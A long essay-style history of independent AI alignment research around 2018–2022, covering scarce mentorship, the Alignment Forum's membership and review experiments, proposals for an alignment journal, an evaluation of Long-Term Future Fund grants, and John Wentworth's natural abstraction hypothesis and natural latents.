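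### Why so few people could mentor

Gleave guessed that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year and still give newcomers adequate mentorship. At that rate, the roughly fifty people who worked mainly on safety in 2018 could have taken in five to fifteen newcomers in a year. Gleave expected the capacity for newcomers to exceed the supply of suitable people eventually, perhaps in three to seven years, but that was too late for someone looking for a supervisor in 2020.

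Organisations also had reasons to avoid risky beginners. Gleave pointed out that firing people tends to damage morale, and that internships and trial periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. An organisation could therefore reject someone who might have turned out very well, rather than try them out.

Mentoring many people takes a lot of time, even when each meeting is short. According to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Hubinger later ran a mentoring programme in which he spoke to each of 14 participants for half an hour a week. These meetings took seven hours a week, not counting time spent preparing for them or reading drafts. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative interviewed the applicants and handled the logistics, but few senior researchers in 2020 had anyone to do this for them.

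Mentoring also took time away from the mentors' own research, and in such a small field there were few others to do it. One reply to the forum question *What are some bottlenecks in AI safety?* lists senior researchers' mentorship time first. It then lists exercises, a textbook and seminars, which would let beginners learn while using less of that time.

The shortage was hardest on people who needed help choosing a problem. AI Safety Support, a small organisation that advised newcomers, told them in 2021 that having their own research ideas mattered most for getting a research job. Even internships often required a research proposal. So applicants had to show they could choose a problem before anyone would teach them how. A beginner with a grant could at least practise, but might spend the whole grant on a bad choice.

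### What help there was

AI Safety Camp did the most to put beginners on shared projects. Its teams gave people like Möhn collaborators for a few months, but only if they could pay for those months. In a much later comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant compared the camp with MATS, a cohort programme that gives participants established mentors. He thought the camp had less impact and produced lower-quality projects, but he noted that its participants were more junior and guessed that it cost about a fiftieth as much. He considered it clearly worth continuing, as something like an early educational programme. This is one person's impression, but it fits the camp's short length. A few months could show beginners whether they liked research, but most would still need supervision afterwards.

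Möhn tried to make up for his lack of colleagues. In *Looking for remote writing partners (for AI alignment research)*, he invited one to three other junior researchers to a weekly video call, where they would spend 15 minutes on each member, discussing research, reviewing drafts and keeping one another disciplined. He got the idea from a research handbook by Wayne Booth and others, who thought most writers benefit chiefly from the discipline of reporting to a group. One person who replied worked on the foundations of agency, far from Möhn's subject. Möhn answered that he would meet anyone and see how it went, and that his own knowledge of machine learning, mathematics and research was at "a rather low level".

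The group reached four members and then shrank to two. When Möhn advertised the empty places, he admitted that the meetings were useful for only some people. He was working on Christiano's proposal, and the other member was studying impact measures. They spent half an hour a week explaining their research to each other, and the questions helped them find gaps in their understanding. The calls gave them some company and a reason to have something ready. But as beginners working on different subjects, they could hardly tell each other whether they were working on the right problem.

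The EA Hotel in Blackpool, by then called CEEALAR, offered daily company. But its guests worked on all sorts of projects, so an alignment researcher could not count on finding another there. Möhn could hardly have used it because he was staying in Kagoshima for his family's sake.

AI Safety Support tried to connect people with existing help. In early 2021 it surveyed people about what was holding them back, then published responses to some of their wishes. People who wanted to work with someone more experienced could apply to AI Safety Camp or for internships, which were usually very competitive. The organisation expected to run its own mentorship programme again but did not know when. It recommended meeting people through a channel on the AI Alignment Slack, a group chat, that paired members with a new contact every month. It also advised people to make friends and to attend events in person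 once the pandemic allowed. It planned more online events, but had to sort out its own funding and staffing first. People who struggled to organise their work could book a coach.

Its answer to someone who wanted decent pay and job security was that junior researchers generally don't get job security. It suggested taking a well-paid career elsewhere and later using the savings to pay a salary to themselves or another AI safety researcher.

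*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a later study, compares the survey's respondents in industry with those in academia. Those in industry were much more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. Academics wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, and surprisingly, they worried less about funding. 89 people in industry and 31 academics answered the question about what would help, so a handful of academics could shift the result by ten percentage points. The comparison does not separate independent researchers from the rest, so it cannot show whether they missed colleagues or mentors more.

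The respondents were not a random sample either. A former member of AI Safety Support, commenting on *Analysis of AI safety surveys*, estimated from the timing of the replies that half of them came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The same person recalled that somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent of respondents had asked for help that they didn't know already existed. Even at the low end, a better list of existing help could have helped one respondent in five.

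People were still looking for others to study with in 2022. That August, Eric K (2022), in *Technical AI Alignment Study Group*, sought people to work through MIRI's list of recommended books with him, partly so that they could hold one another to the plan. Nobody replied publicly, though some people may have written to him privately.

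## 2020–2021: getting feedback on the Alignment Forum

For researchers who, like Möhn, had few contacts to ask for feedback, the Alignment Forum was the obvious place to seek it. In an announcement that Pablo (2022) quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founders explained that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They built a website because they expected it to make peer review much faster and more comprehensive. Comments could arrive quickly, but by 2021 some regular authors said they got hardly any.

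### How a post reached the forum

The LessWrong team runs the Alignment Forum and LessWrong from one database, and everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong. Only members could post and comment on the forum directly, and it had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its FAQ. Everyone else wrote on LessWrong, where a member or an administrator could promote a post or comment to the forum. The author could then answer comments there. A post that nobody promoted stayed on LessWrong among articles on other subjects, and researchers who read only the forum never saw it.

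One administrator said in 2021 that good, relevant comments usually appeared on the forum within a day. But authors whose work did not appear could not tell whether members had rejected it or never read it. One LessWrong contributor found the selection of his posts so haphazard that he asked for an explanation or more control. Otherwise, he wanted all of them removed from the forum so that visitors to his profile there would not get a false picture of his work.

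The administrators kept the forum small so that researchers could trust what they found there, even if that meant missing some good work. Readers wanted the kind of work that independent researchers produced. In a survey, 34 early users rated on a five-point scale how often they wanted to see different kinds of work. New theoretical research scored 4.4 and machine learning research 4.2. Summaries and explanations of earlier research, which are easier for beginners to write, scored 3.7.

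Readers could also vote. Each site kept its own score, called karma, and LessWrong showed a combined total next to the forum's score. A 2021 post discussed below has 24 points on the forum and apparently 65 combined, so most of its points came from outside the forum's membership. The administrators described voting as a distributed rating of quality and compared it to peer review.

Votes on the Alignment Forum measure how much readers like a post and give no reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about when powerful AI might arrive, suggested looking hardest for mistakes in the posts with the most karma, since those were presumably the ones people liked. Low scores were even less informative. Gordon Seidoh Worley posted a summary of a paper he had published and got few responses. He could not tell whether readers disagreed with his method, found it obvious or had some other reason for not responding.

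### The membership complaint

In 2021 a PhD student who studied interpretability, or how to understand what goes on inside trained models, published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied for membership twice in 2020 and a third time by April 2021, and had heard nothing. Meanwhile the student and Owen Shen, a member, had written a review of the field that summarized 70 papers. Shen asked a moderator about the applications in December and again in April. The student learned only after the second inquiry that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators promoted them.

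Shen published the review from his own account. The student was listed as co-author but could not answer comments, and Shen had to make every correction. When Shen asked whether the review had changed anything, the moderator refused to promote the student, then admitted that nobody was responsible for promotions.

The student's main objections were that the forum was in effect closed to academics, industry researchers and independent researchers without contacts, and that sending them to LessWrong first made AI safety look like a branch of the rationality community. The student had an academic audience and did not want the review to appear only on LessWrong.

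An administrator apologised and explained that the team had never intended to answer individual applications, and used the form to collect information for occasional rounds of invitations. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, another copy of the same discussion, quotes the form, which warned applicants that the forum accepted very few new members and advised them to post on LessWrong. The administrator also clarified that most people with posts on the forum were not members, and compared members to curators rather than authors because they could promote other people's work. The student had been unable to answer comments because of a software bug, which the administrator promised to fix.

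The administrator defended the closed design by saying that nearly all the researchers consulted before the launch had refused to take part in an open forum. People who had used trial memberships elsewhere disliked them, and a trial would shut out anyone who failed it.

Most of this is reasonable, but an applicant could not have known it. The student called the process "a waiting-and-hoping game" and thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference. Someone without a friend on the inside would have been worse off. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator says the usual routes were writing good comments on LessWrong, having a name the moderator recognised for good alignment work, or attending the right event. The last two were hard for a newcomer who lived far from Berkeley.

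The complaint changed the rules. The student argued that a one-sentence reason for a rejection would anger authors less than no reason. The administrator had said that giving full feedback on every submission would occupy two or three people full time, but now proposed a trial of a lighter process. From August 2021, anyone could submit work directly to the forum. It appeared on LessWrong at once, and within three days an administrator either accepted it to the forum or rejected it with an explanation of at least one sentence. The forum still published these rules in August 2026. They guaranteed that someone would look at non-members' work, but not that anyone would comment on it.

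### Why Adam Shimi published late

Shimi, who was working with Evan Hubinger and would soon have an LTFF grant, posted on the forum regularly. He wanted it to be his main source of criticism, because more researchers read it than he knew personally and because public discussion helps a field grow. But he complained that he got no feedback at all on 99 per cent of his posts, which was not an exact count. When he shared a draft as a private Google document, he always got useful remarks.

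He felt unable to post his work and then ask the same people to read it. They already read the forum, so a request after publication sounded to him like a complaint that they had not commented. He also could not know whether they had read the post and found it dull or were planning to reply the next week, whereas he knew they had not seen a private draft. Once he had published, he felt he could no longer ask the readers whose advice he most needed, so he decided never to post anything until he had collected all the feedback he could get.

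Getting private feedback before posting made sense for Shimi, but it meant that the best-placed critics had already discussed his work by the time it reached the forum. It also relied on contacts, and Shimi felt bad that newcomers could not do the same. The advice for newcomers in the forum's FAQ was to write up their thoughts and post them on LessWrong for feedback, the opposite of what had worked for him.

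Another researcher suggested sending people the link as soon as a post was published, before they could have seen it. Shimi agreed that this would remove the uncertainty, but it still felt too pushy to him on a site with only a few posts a day. He wondered whether the feeling was only in his head, in which case a bolder author could have published early without losing much.

His diagnosis doesn't depend on that, however. He thought people gave feedback reliably only when they felt some obligation, as when a colleague sends a draft or an editor asks for a review. That week, for example, he had spent a couple of hours commenting on a colleague's 25-page document, but he hadn't left decent feedback on the forum in a long time. He proposed that volunteers promise to comment on posts at a fixed rate, perhaps one a week, with priority for authors who had no network. A formal review, with a label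 for posts that passed, could come later.

### The review experiment

On 16 February 2021 Shimi announced a trial of in-depth public reviews with Joe Collman, whom the LTFF had funded in 2019 to work on debate, and Jérémy Perret. *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021) asked readers to nominate posts for the three to review. They planned to ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and to use the answers to write guidelines for an official process. The LessWrong team supported the trial but did not run it.

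They would consider any research on the forum, but not podcast transcripts or lists of links, and asked people to explain their nominations. Five people replied, all nominating their own work. John Wentworth offered five posts and invited people to attack them. He thought a forum for half-formed ideas had to tolerate gaps, but that authors should be able to ask for harsh criticism once they were confident. Charlie Steiner nominated a post that had never received any feedback. Another contributor asked why readers had taken his article on quantum computing as a recommendation to study the subject, when it argued that quantum computing would not help with alignment.

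The first review, *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* (2021), covered a post by Kokotajlo. He asked what people could build with existing techniques and twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing power, a trillionfold increase. He described five possible systems, including a program trained on every game in a large online store and a simulation of evolution. He argued that anyone who found these plausible should expect that AI able to transform society would probably need no more computing power than that. Ajeya Cotra had put the chance at only about half in a report on the same question.

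Shimi wrote the review and the other two approved it. He first summarised Kokotajlo's argument to show that they had understood it, then judged it on its own terms, then discussed its importance for the field and what research should follow. All three found the scenarios worrying and thought the argument succeeded if they accepted its premise. They also wanted more detail. One of them half remembered that people had written the scoring rule for AlphaStar, a game-playing program, by hand, which would have made human labour a bottleneck. He checked and found that the program had learned the rule from human games, and they thought Kokotajlo should have explained this.

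They mainly criticized Kokotajlo for assuming, without defending it, that a trillion times more computing power could become available soon. They admitted that they had not studied Cotra's report in full.

Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers in a comment on the review, but said that his post did not assume this and that he did not believe it. He was using Cotra's method, which first estimates how much more computing power would be needed with the knowledge of 2020, then projects how much will become available. His argument concerned the first step. If a smaller increase is more likely to be enough, the expected date moves closer even if the trillionfold increase never happens. An organiser of LessWrong's later reviews agreed that the reviewers had misdescribed the post.

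Because the exchange was public, readers could at least see both the criticism and the answer. But three careful reviewers had misunderstood a central premise. One question behind the project was whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, and this evidence suggests that doing so takes more knowledge of the subject than these reviewers had.

Another reader asked whether the reviewers got permission first. Public criticism is uncomfortable, and fear of it might keep authors from sharing unfinished ideas. Shimi agreed to notify authors but not to ask for consent, because he thought anyone who posted research publicly would value a thoughtful review.

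A second review, of a research agenda called "Learning Normativity", followed on 6 June 2021. Shimi had earlier doubted that anyone could review an agenda, as opposed to the research behind it. Collman had disagreed, though he worried that reviewers might favour paths that were easy to justify. According to its page, the series, *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, was meant to give a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. The three reviewers do not seem to have published the guidelines they hoped for, or to have explained why the reviews stopped. They may have stopped because each review took the time of three researchers.

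### The proposal for a journal

In January 2021 Shimi had made a more ambitious proposal, to start a journal for alignment research (*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, 2021). Machine learning conferences rarely accepted work such as the mesa-optimiser paper that helped Joar Skalse get his grant, and if they did, their reviewers probably ignored what mattered for alignment. Shimi wanted editors from each large laboratory and perhaps some independent researchers. Authors would explain how their work helped with alignment and whether publishing it could be dangerous. At least one reviewer would come from a different part of the field. The journal would publish the reviews under the reviewers' names, since in such a small field people would guess who wrote them anyway.

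An earlier proposal, *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal*, already listed an obvious objection, that reviewing and editing would take researchers away from research. Shimi replied that reviewing takes far less time than mentoring and that reviewers discover new ideas. Other readers raised problems that were harder to answer:

- **Prestige.** One commenter thought that a journal's main job was to certify quality, and that a new one would have too little standing to do it. Another had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they appeared in an existing journal on general AI.
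- **Isolation.** A separate journal might cut safety researchers off from the rest of AI and do little for their academic careers.
- **Gatekeeping.** A former physicist had received one useful remark from all the reviews of her or his papers, about a typing error in an equation. The rest had only decided who got published. The same commenter later became more hopeful, after hearing of cases where review worked well.
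- **Divided attention.** When the idea came up again later, a reader objected that researchers already had too many places to check, and preferred to pay people for good reviews on LessWrong and the forum.

The commenter who stressed prestige also listed conditions that would justify a journal, including several senior professors willing to edit it and more than 20 great papers a year that leading venues would not take. He guessed that there were then about two such papers a year. If he was right, a journal would have had very few papers to certify. But Shimi mainly wanted criticism for ordinary work and for newcomers, and the estimate did not count those papers.

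He responded by proposing a smaller scheme in which forum authors would spend a token to request a review and earn one by reviewing someone else's post. Newcomers could earn their first token by writing a clear explanation of existing research. The commenter who had mentioned the general AI journal was interested enough to try this as an experiment.

### Private comments and outside critics

Some researchers thought they already got enough feedback from good colleagues who read their drafts and from comments on the forum. In a later discussion Seb Farquhar, a machine learning researcher, replied that this was unlikely to produce enough criticism. He argued that authors ask for too few comments from people who think differently, because those comments are the most uncomfortable and take the most effort to use, and that too few people offer careful criticism because it is hard work. He worried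 that alignment researchers would form cliques whose members felt good about their own work and ignored everyone else's concerns.

Farquhar's argument fits Shimi's experience. Shimi got useful remarks, but because he had chosen the people who gave them, readers can't tell how the work would fare with anyone else. For an independent researcher with few contacts, even friendly comments were scarce.

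Conferences could supply critics whom the author had not chosen, but Farquhar noted that few reviewers knew alignment well and that they often complained about side issues. One independent researcher told him that the skills needed to write conference papers were too hard to learn alone and wished someone would teach them. Farquhar answered that learning to write such papers is one of the main things doctoral students do in their first year or two.

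| | Forum comment | Conference peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At once, or never | Four months counts as good |
| Depth | Often about whether the work is worth doing | Mostly about methods and details, often from reviewers who don't know alignment |
| Independence | Readers choose what to discuss, and may know the author | Organisers choose the reviewers |
| Power to reject | Administrators can keep a post off the forum, but it stays on LessWrong | Organisers can refuse to publish the paper |

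The contrast in depth comes from comments on *Review AI Alignment posts*, which LessWrong's administrators published in the winter of 2022–23. The limited power to reject posts suited beginners, who could post a poor idea and still post a better one later. It also meant that an idea could stay on the site for years unchecked, and funders would later read such posts as evidence about applicants.

### Attempts after 2021

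The administrators had hesitated to create an official review process because a preparadigmatic field has no shared standards of quality. That winter they tried to use LessWrong's existing yearly vote on the best posts of an earlier year. Readers had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, and the administrators asked people who wanted better review to write reviews.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that reviewers would improve posts much. He had often complained that alignment posts were confused or made claims without arguing for them, but he thought reviewers would need better judgement than the authors to fix that. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about which research was worth doing. Another commenter pointed out that reviewers could help without making fewer mistakes than the author, as long as they made different ones. Shah accepted this but still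 did not expect them to catch much.

Shah also gave a practical reason for keeping his comments private. He sent authors feedback, mostly on papers, but writing it for the public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain more to strangers and would hold himself to a higher standard. This is a strong argument for people who have colleagues like him, but it doesn't help those who lack such colleagues.

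Five years after Shimi's proposal, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal with many of the same features. In *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), they planned to pay reviewers, publish their names, and have them write a summary of each paper. Paying reviewers would give them the sense of obligation that Shimi had found missing. MacKinlay and Riedel expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. They would start with theoretical work, which conferences served worst. Their advisers included Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute.

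They admitted that the journal could fail or become a bottleneck where people chased status. One commenter, worried about a flood of worthless submissions, suggested that authors pay a deposit, which reviewers would keep if they rejected the paper as junk. Either Riedel or MacKinlay liked the idea but expected trouble with university administrators. The commenter then proposed asking for the deposit only from authors who said they were independent researchers.

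## 2021: what the funded researchers had produced

By 2021 the LTFF had been paying individuals for two years, long enough to check what they had done with the money. In June 2021 Nuño Sempere, a regular writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, published a short evaluation of the fund's early grants. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor had already done one.

### Sempere's evaluation

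In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) evaluated the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who had recently been a guest manager of the fund, suggested the project. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and compared what he found with the fund's reasons for making the grant. He worked mostly alone and contacted few people, because he wanted 80 per cent of the value of a full evaluation in 20 per cent of the time.

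| Outcome, in Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he thought readers might see a conflict of interest. Adding them back gives 28 grants, which matches the five from November 2018 plus the 23 that the managers first recommended in April 2019. So he seems to have included the two projects that a private donor eventually paid for.

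Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did as well as expected or better, and they account for 41 per cent of the money. Excluding the six grants with very little information raises the share to 11 of 17, or 65 per cent. Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate" but did not explain how he got it. The share of the money is just above that range. Counting 11 successes out of all 28 grants gives 39 per cent, which is within the range, but this treats the five grants he never judged as failures.

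The result depends heavily on those six grants, which account for 36 per cent of the money, more than any other group. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no trace online had produced nothing. He then followed up with some of them and found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. Even if he judged all the other grants correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent, depending on how the six turned out.

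When a reader asked what he meant by "expected", Sempere replied that he judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's explanation or something similarly valuable. His ratings therefore don't measure how much good a project did. He published two of them. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. Vyacheslav Matyuhin had received $50,000 to run a community centre in Moscow. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected because the centre survived and moved its events online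 during the pandemic.

This makes it hard to say whether the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Sempere was partly disappointed by the result, but he thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. One commenter thought that a fund with so many successes was being too cautious. Another pointed out that, of the 17 grants with a clear verdict, six had beaten expectations, five had met them and six had fallen short, which suggests that the managers had a realistic idea of what to expect. That last reading makes the best use of the table, which puts modest and enormous successes in the same row even though hits-based giving depends on how good the best grants are. A commenter suggested adding a row for grants that did far better than expected.

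The evaluation also covers grants for conferences, community centres and forecasting, and only five of its 28 grants went to named individuals for alignment research. Wentworth's first grant came in November 2019, too late to be included. In the comments, Sempere said individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare them with. He said most people pursuing a research direction had done well in ways an outsider could see. The others seemed to have had vaguer plans, but he suspected he might be calling plans vague because they had failed.

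He also found that grantees with experience of the work they proposed "seem to have done significantly better". He described a model in which people pursue a direction for free, show they can do it and get paid later. He noted that it has drawbacks but didn't list them. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing. Byrnes, who blogged for a year alongside his job, fits the model, while upskilling grants are for people who don't. There is also reason to be careful with the finding, because people who have already been doing the work usually have a blog or a list of publications, so a web search turns up more of their output whether or not they did better.

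Sempere wrote a private version with a verdict on every grant and shared it with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it somewhat useful. He did not publish it because he thought some grantees would find a public verdict unfair or stressful. Researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and most of them had taken sensible risks that did not work out. His verdicts were also speculative, and a mistake could do a lot of harm to the grantee. One 2019 grantee offered to have their verdict published. The executive director of EA Funds, who welcomed the evaluation, suggested paying $2,000 for any review that earned more than 120 points on the forum, whatever its conclusions.

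Readers therefore know roughly how many grants succeeded, but not which ones. Anyone who wants to know what alignment research the grants produced has to look at the research itself.

### The grants of 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund made 27 grants worth $1,650,795 in the round it reported in May 2021, more than the $1.4 million it had spent in all of 2020. Asya Bergal now chaired the fund. Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka were the other regular managers, and Gooen, Daniel Eth and Evan Hubinger were guest managers. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported another 18 grants worth $982,469 in the fund's *July 2021* report.

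On a generous count, seven of these 45 grants paid self-employed people to do alignment research. Those seven grants totaled about $274,000, roughly a tenth of the money. A single PhD grant, to Amon Elders, was for $250,000.

Two of the seven grants went to people whose earlier output the managers could now assess. Alex Flint had been working independently for about a year and received $80,000 to continue. He studied the unnoticed assumptions researchers make when they describe intelligent systems. Habryka thought Flint's work was among the best by independent researchers because he reduced loosely stated problems to something more essential. Habryka also thought that Flint sometimes lost something important in the process, but that this at least helped show where the important part was.

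Joe Collman, one of Shimi's two fellow reviewers on the Alignment Forum, received $35,000, his third grant since 2019, and was still working on AI safety via debate. According to Gleave, Collman had found a new problem with the method and proposed fixing it by splitting each debater into separate agents, one of which works without knowing certain facts. Gleave thought this was promising but could not assess it fully because Collman had not yet written it up in detail. Gleave usually expected a series of finished projects after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because high-risk problems may not yield results quickly, but warned that concrete output would count for more next time.

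Tegan McCaslin, who worked on AI forecasting, received $80,401, also her third grant. She had finished a report comparing the brains of birds and primates and drafted another comparing biological evolution with machine learning. Eth thought her questions were important and neglected, but that she had too few data points to draw strong conclusions. He warned that people who work alone for years may drift away from the research the field needs, get little feedback on their work or skills, and see good work go unnoticed because no organisation circulates it. He recommended that she post more unfinished work in public.

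The July write-up also announced that grantees could now choose whether the fund published a report on them. This protected people who did not want public comments on their work, but it also made Sempere's evaluation harder to repeat on later grants.

### Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth received $35,000 in spring 2021 to develop tools for testing what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not score it.

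An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a short summary of a system that keeps whatever matters far away and drops the rest. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but a few numbers such as its temperature and pressure are enough to predict its effect on a thermometer across the room. Frequent collisions soon scramble any other detail about a molecule beyond recovery. The temperature remains useful because it depends on the total energy, which collisions pass between molecules but do not destroy.

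His hypothesis has three parts:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything that is relevant far away.
- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "car".
- **Convergence.** Very different minds, including artificial ones, learn to use roughly the same summaries.

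If all three parts are true, alignment becomes much easier. People care about trees and other people, not about arrangements of atoms, so an AI system meant to respect human wishes needs goals that refer to such things. That is difficult if the system divides the world up in some alien way. If it has learned roughly the same concept of a person as humans have, its designers only need to find that concept inside the system and connect it to the system's goals. In an earlier post, Wentworth had argued that for this reason there was a real chance that training would produce aligned systems more or less by default. That post was Hubinger's favourite of Wentworth's.

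Hubinger, who wrote the fund's explanation of the grant, found the project very exciting, though he did not expect it to change his mind much about whether alignment would happen by default. He said he would have supported Wentworth even if the project had not appealed to him, because he wanted researchers who had done good work to have something like tenure, so they could pursue ideas that others doubted. He said his MIRI colleagues Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were also keen for the work to continue.

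### The test and what became of it

Wentworth set aside six months for the work. He would first run a detailed simulation of something realistic, work out which information about one part was relevant to distant parts, and see whether a short summary could contain it. Then he would check whether people recognised the summaries as familiar concepts. Finally, he would train AI systems in simulated worlds whose abstractions he already knew and look for those abstractions inside the trained systems. He imagined ending up with a thermometer for abstractions, a program that could list the natural concepts in any environment.

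The calculations were too large to do directly. For example, describing how the state of one lump of wood in a chair depends on the state of a lump in another part of the chair means listing every combination of the states of the tiny patches in both, and that list grows exponentially with the number of patches. Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. He hoped to extend it by treating more complicated systems as linear over small regions.

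Wentworth explained why this failed in his progress report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Most real systems are chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they swamp everything else. A chaotic system repeatedly travels a long way and then returns very close to where it began. Someone who looks only at a small region misses what happens between the system's departure and its return, so no set of small linear approximations can show which information chaos destroys. Wentworth had hoped to move quickly back and forth between theory and experiment, but he went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing".

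His main result from the six months was a theorem he named after the children's game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line. It concerns a system surrounded by nested shells, where any influence on the outside has to pass through every shell in turn. Each shell can lose information about the centre but cannot add any, so the amount that gets through falls until it levels off. Wentworth showed that the surviving information is carried by quantities that are exactly equal from one shell to the next, as energy is conserved in a gas, and that all other information is lost. Finding these quantities means solving equations, which is much easier than the calculation he had started with.

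He found the main step early but discarded it because he thought it applied only to systems with no randomness. Two and a half months later, while puzzling over a diagram of the shells, he realised he had already found the condition he needed.

At the end of the report, he felt very close to his first big milestone, a program that takes in a simulation and returns its natural abstractions. He had not run any of the three kinds of experiment. A reader praised him for keeping the community informed but advised most people to wait for the final results.

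Wentworth did not go on to run the big experiments. In the summer of 2022 he ran some fairly simple checks on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, then continued working on the theory. He had done what the grant paid for, which was to develop tools that would make a test possible, but the question he wanted to test was still open.

### Uptake and criticism

Other people took up the idea. AXRP, a podcast about research on the dangers of AI, covered it in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The LTFF had given the podcast $5,280 for technical support in the same round as Wentworth's grant. In March 2023, three researchers published a long summary of his work after checking their understanding with him in person. They formalised his arguments and wrote out the proofs he had only sketched. One of them later explained that many newcomers had been excited about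 the idea and had overestimated its progress.

They raised several objections, and Wentworth accepted a good part of them:

- **Which variables.** What counts as shared information can depend on how someone describes a system. Physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and in that description the information is distributed differently. Wentworth replied that physical effects act locally, so the world comes already divided into patches of space. One of the critics was not convinced that this settled the matter.
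- **Infinite limits.** His theorems held for systems of infinite size, but people apply abstractions to finite ones. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that finite systems had turned out harder than he expected.
- **Unsupported claims.** He had assumed that the surviving information would always be a short summary, as it often is in physics. He conceded that this was perhaps not true in general and that he had been overexcited at the time.
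- **Few experiments.** The critics thought it was a bad sign that nearly two years after he announced the project, nobody had run a major test of a hypothesis that he himself called mainly empirical.

Wentworth replied to the last objection that he wanted to find the right answers quickly, and that universities reward people for defending results rather than discovering things. He saw no point in formal precision until he knew which definitions were right. One critic agreed that academics overdo it, but thought more precision would have helped Wentworth reach true results sooner. The same critic worried about people who think constantly about important problems and never produce a usable result. Neither could prove the other wrong, and an independent researcher has no supervisor to settle such a question. Another reviewer, who admitted the review was not thorough, credited Wentworth with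 good intuitions and a plan for the whole problem, but found the technical ideas oversold.

There are also doubts about the hypothesis itself. When Wentworth first announced the project, a commenter brought up traditional Polynesian navigators, who judge how far they have travelled by picturing a third island, which may not exist, and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists found this confusing and thought the island was an emergency stop, while the navigators were just as confused by Western maps. Both groups were human and knew the same ocean, but their tools had given them different concepts. Wentworth accepted that minds use different abstractions depending on what they need. A tribe on a tropical island, for example, has no use for the concept of snow. But he claimed that there aren't several slightly different natural concepts of snow, so two people who both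 have the concept will understand each other after a few examples. This claim is weaker than the original slogan, but it would still help with alignment if the AI system has the concepts that matter to people. It is more likely to have the concept of "tree" than "justice", which probably depends on the accidents of human evolution.

Another commenter found it hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Its supporters say that most minds will converge on the same abstractions, so they can dismiss any pair of minds that does not as an exception.

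### Natural latents

In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a much more precise version, *Natural Latents*. They ask when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden quantities, which statisticians call "latent variables" or "latents". Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions.

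The first condition is mediation. Once Alice knows Λ, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part on its own is enough to work out Λ, with at most a small uncertainty ε left over:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy before anyone sees the result.

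Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas in a closed container. Measuring either chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one chunk are independent of those in the other, so temperature mediates between the chunks.

Now suppose Bob has never heard of temperature. He uses some other quantity, perhaps a complicated one, that accounts for everything the two chunks have in common. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, so it is one of the things they have in common. Bob's quantity must therefore contain the temperature, and Alice can calculate it from that quantity.

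Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents offer this guarantee. Bob can choose a silly concept, such as the complete state of the first chunk. That counts as an explanation, because someone who knows everything about the first chunk has nothing left to learn about it from the second. If Alice's concept must be calculable from any concept Bob might choose, it must be calculable from the first chunk alone. The same argument applies to the second chunk, so her concept must be calculable from either chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

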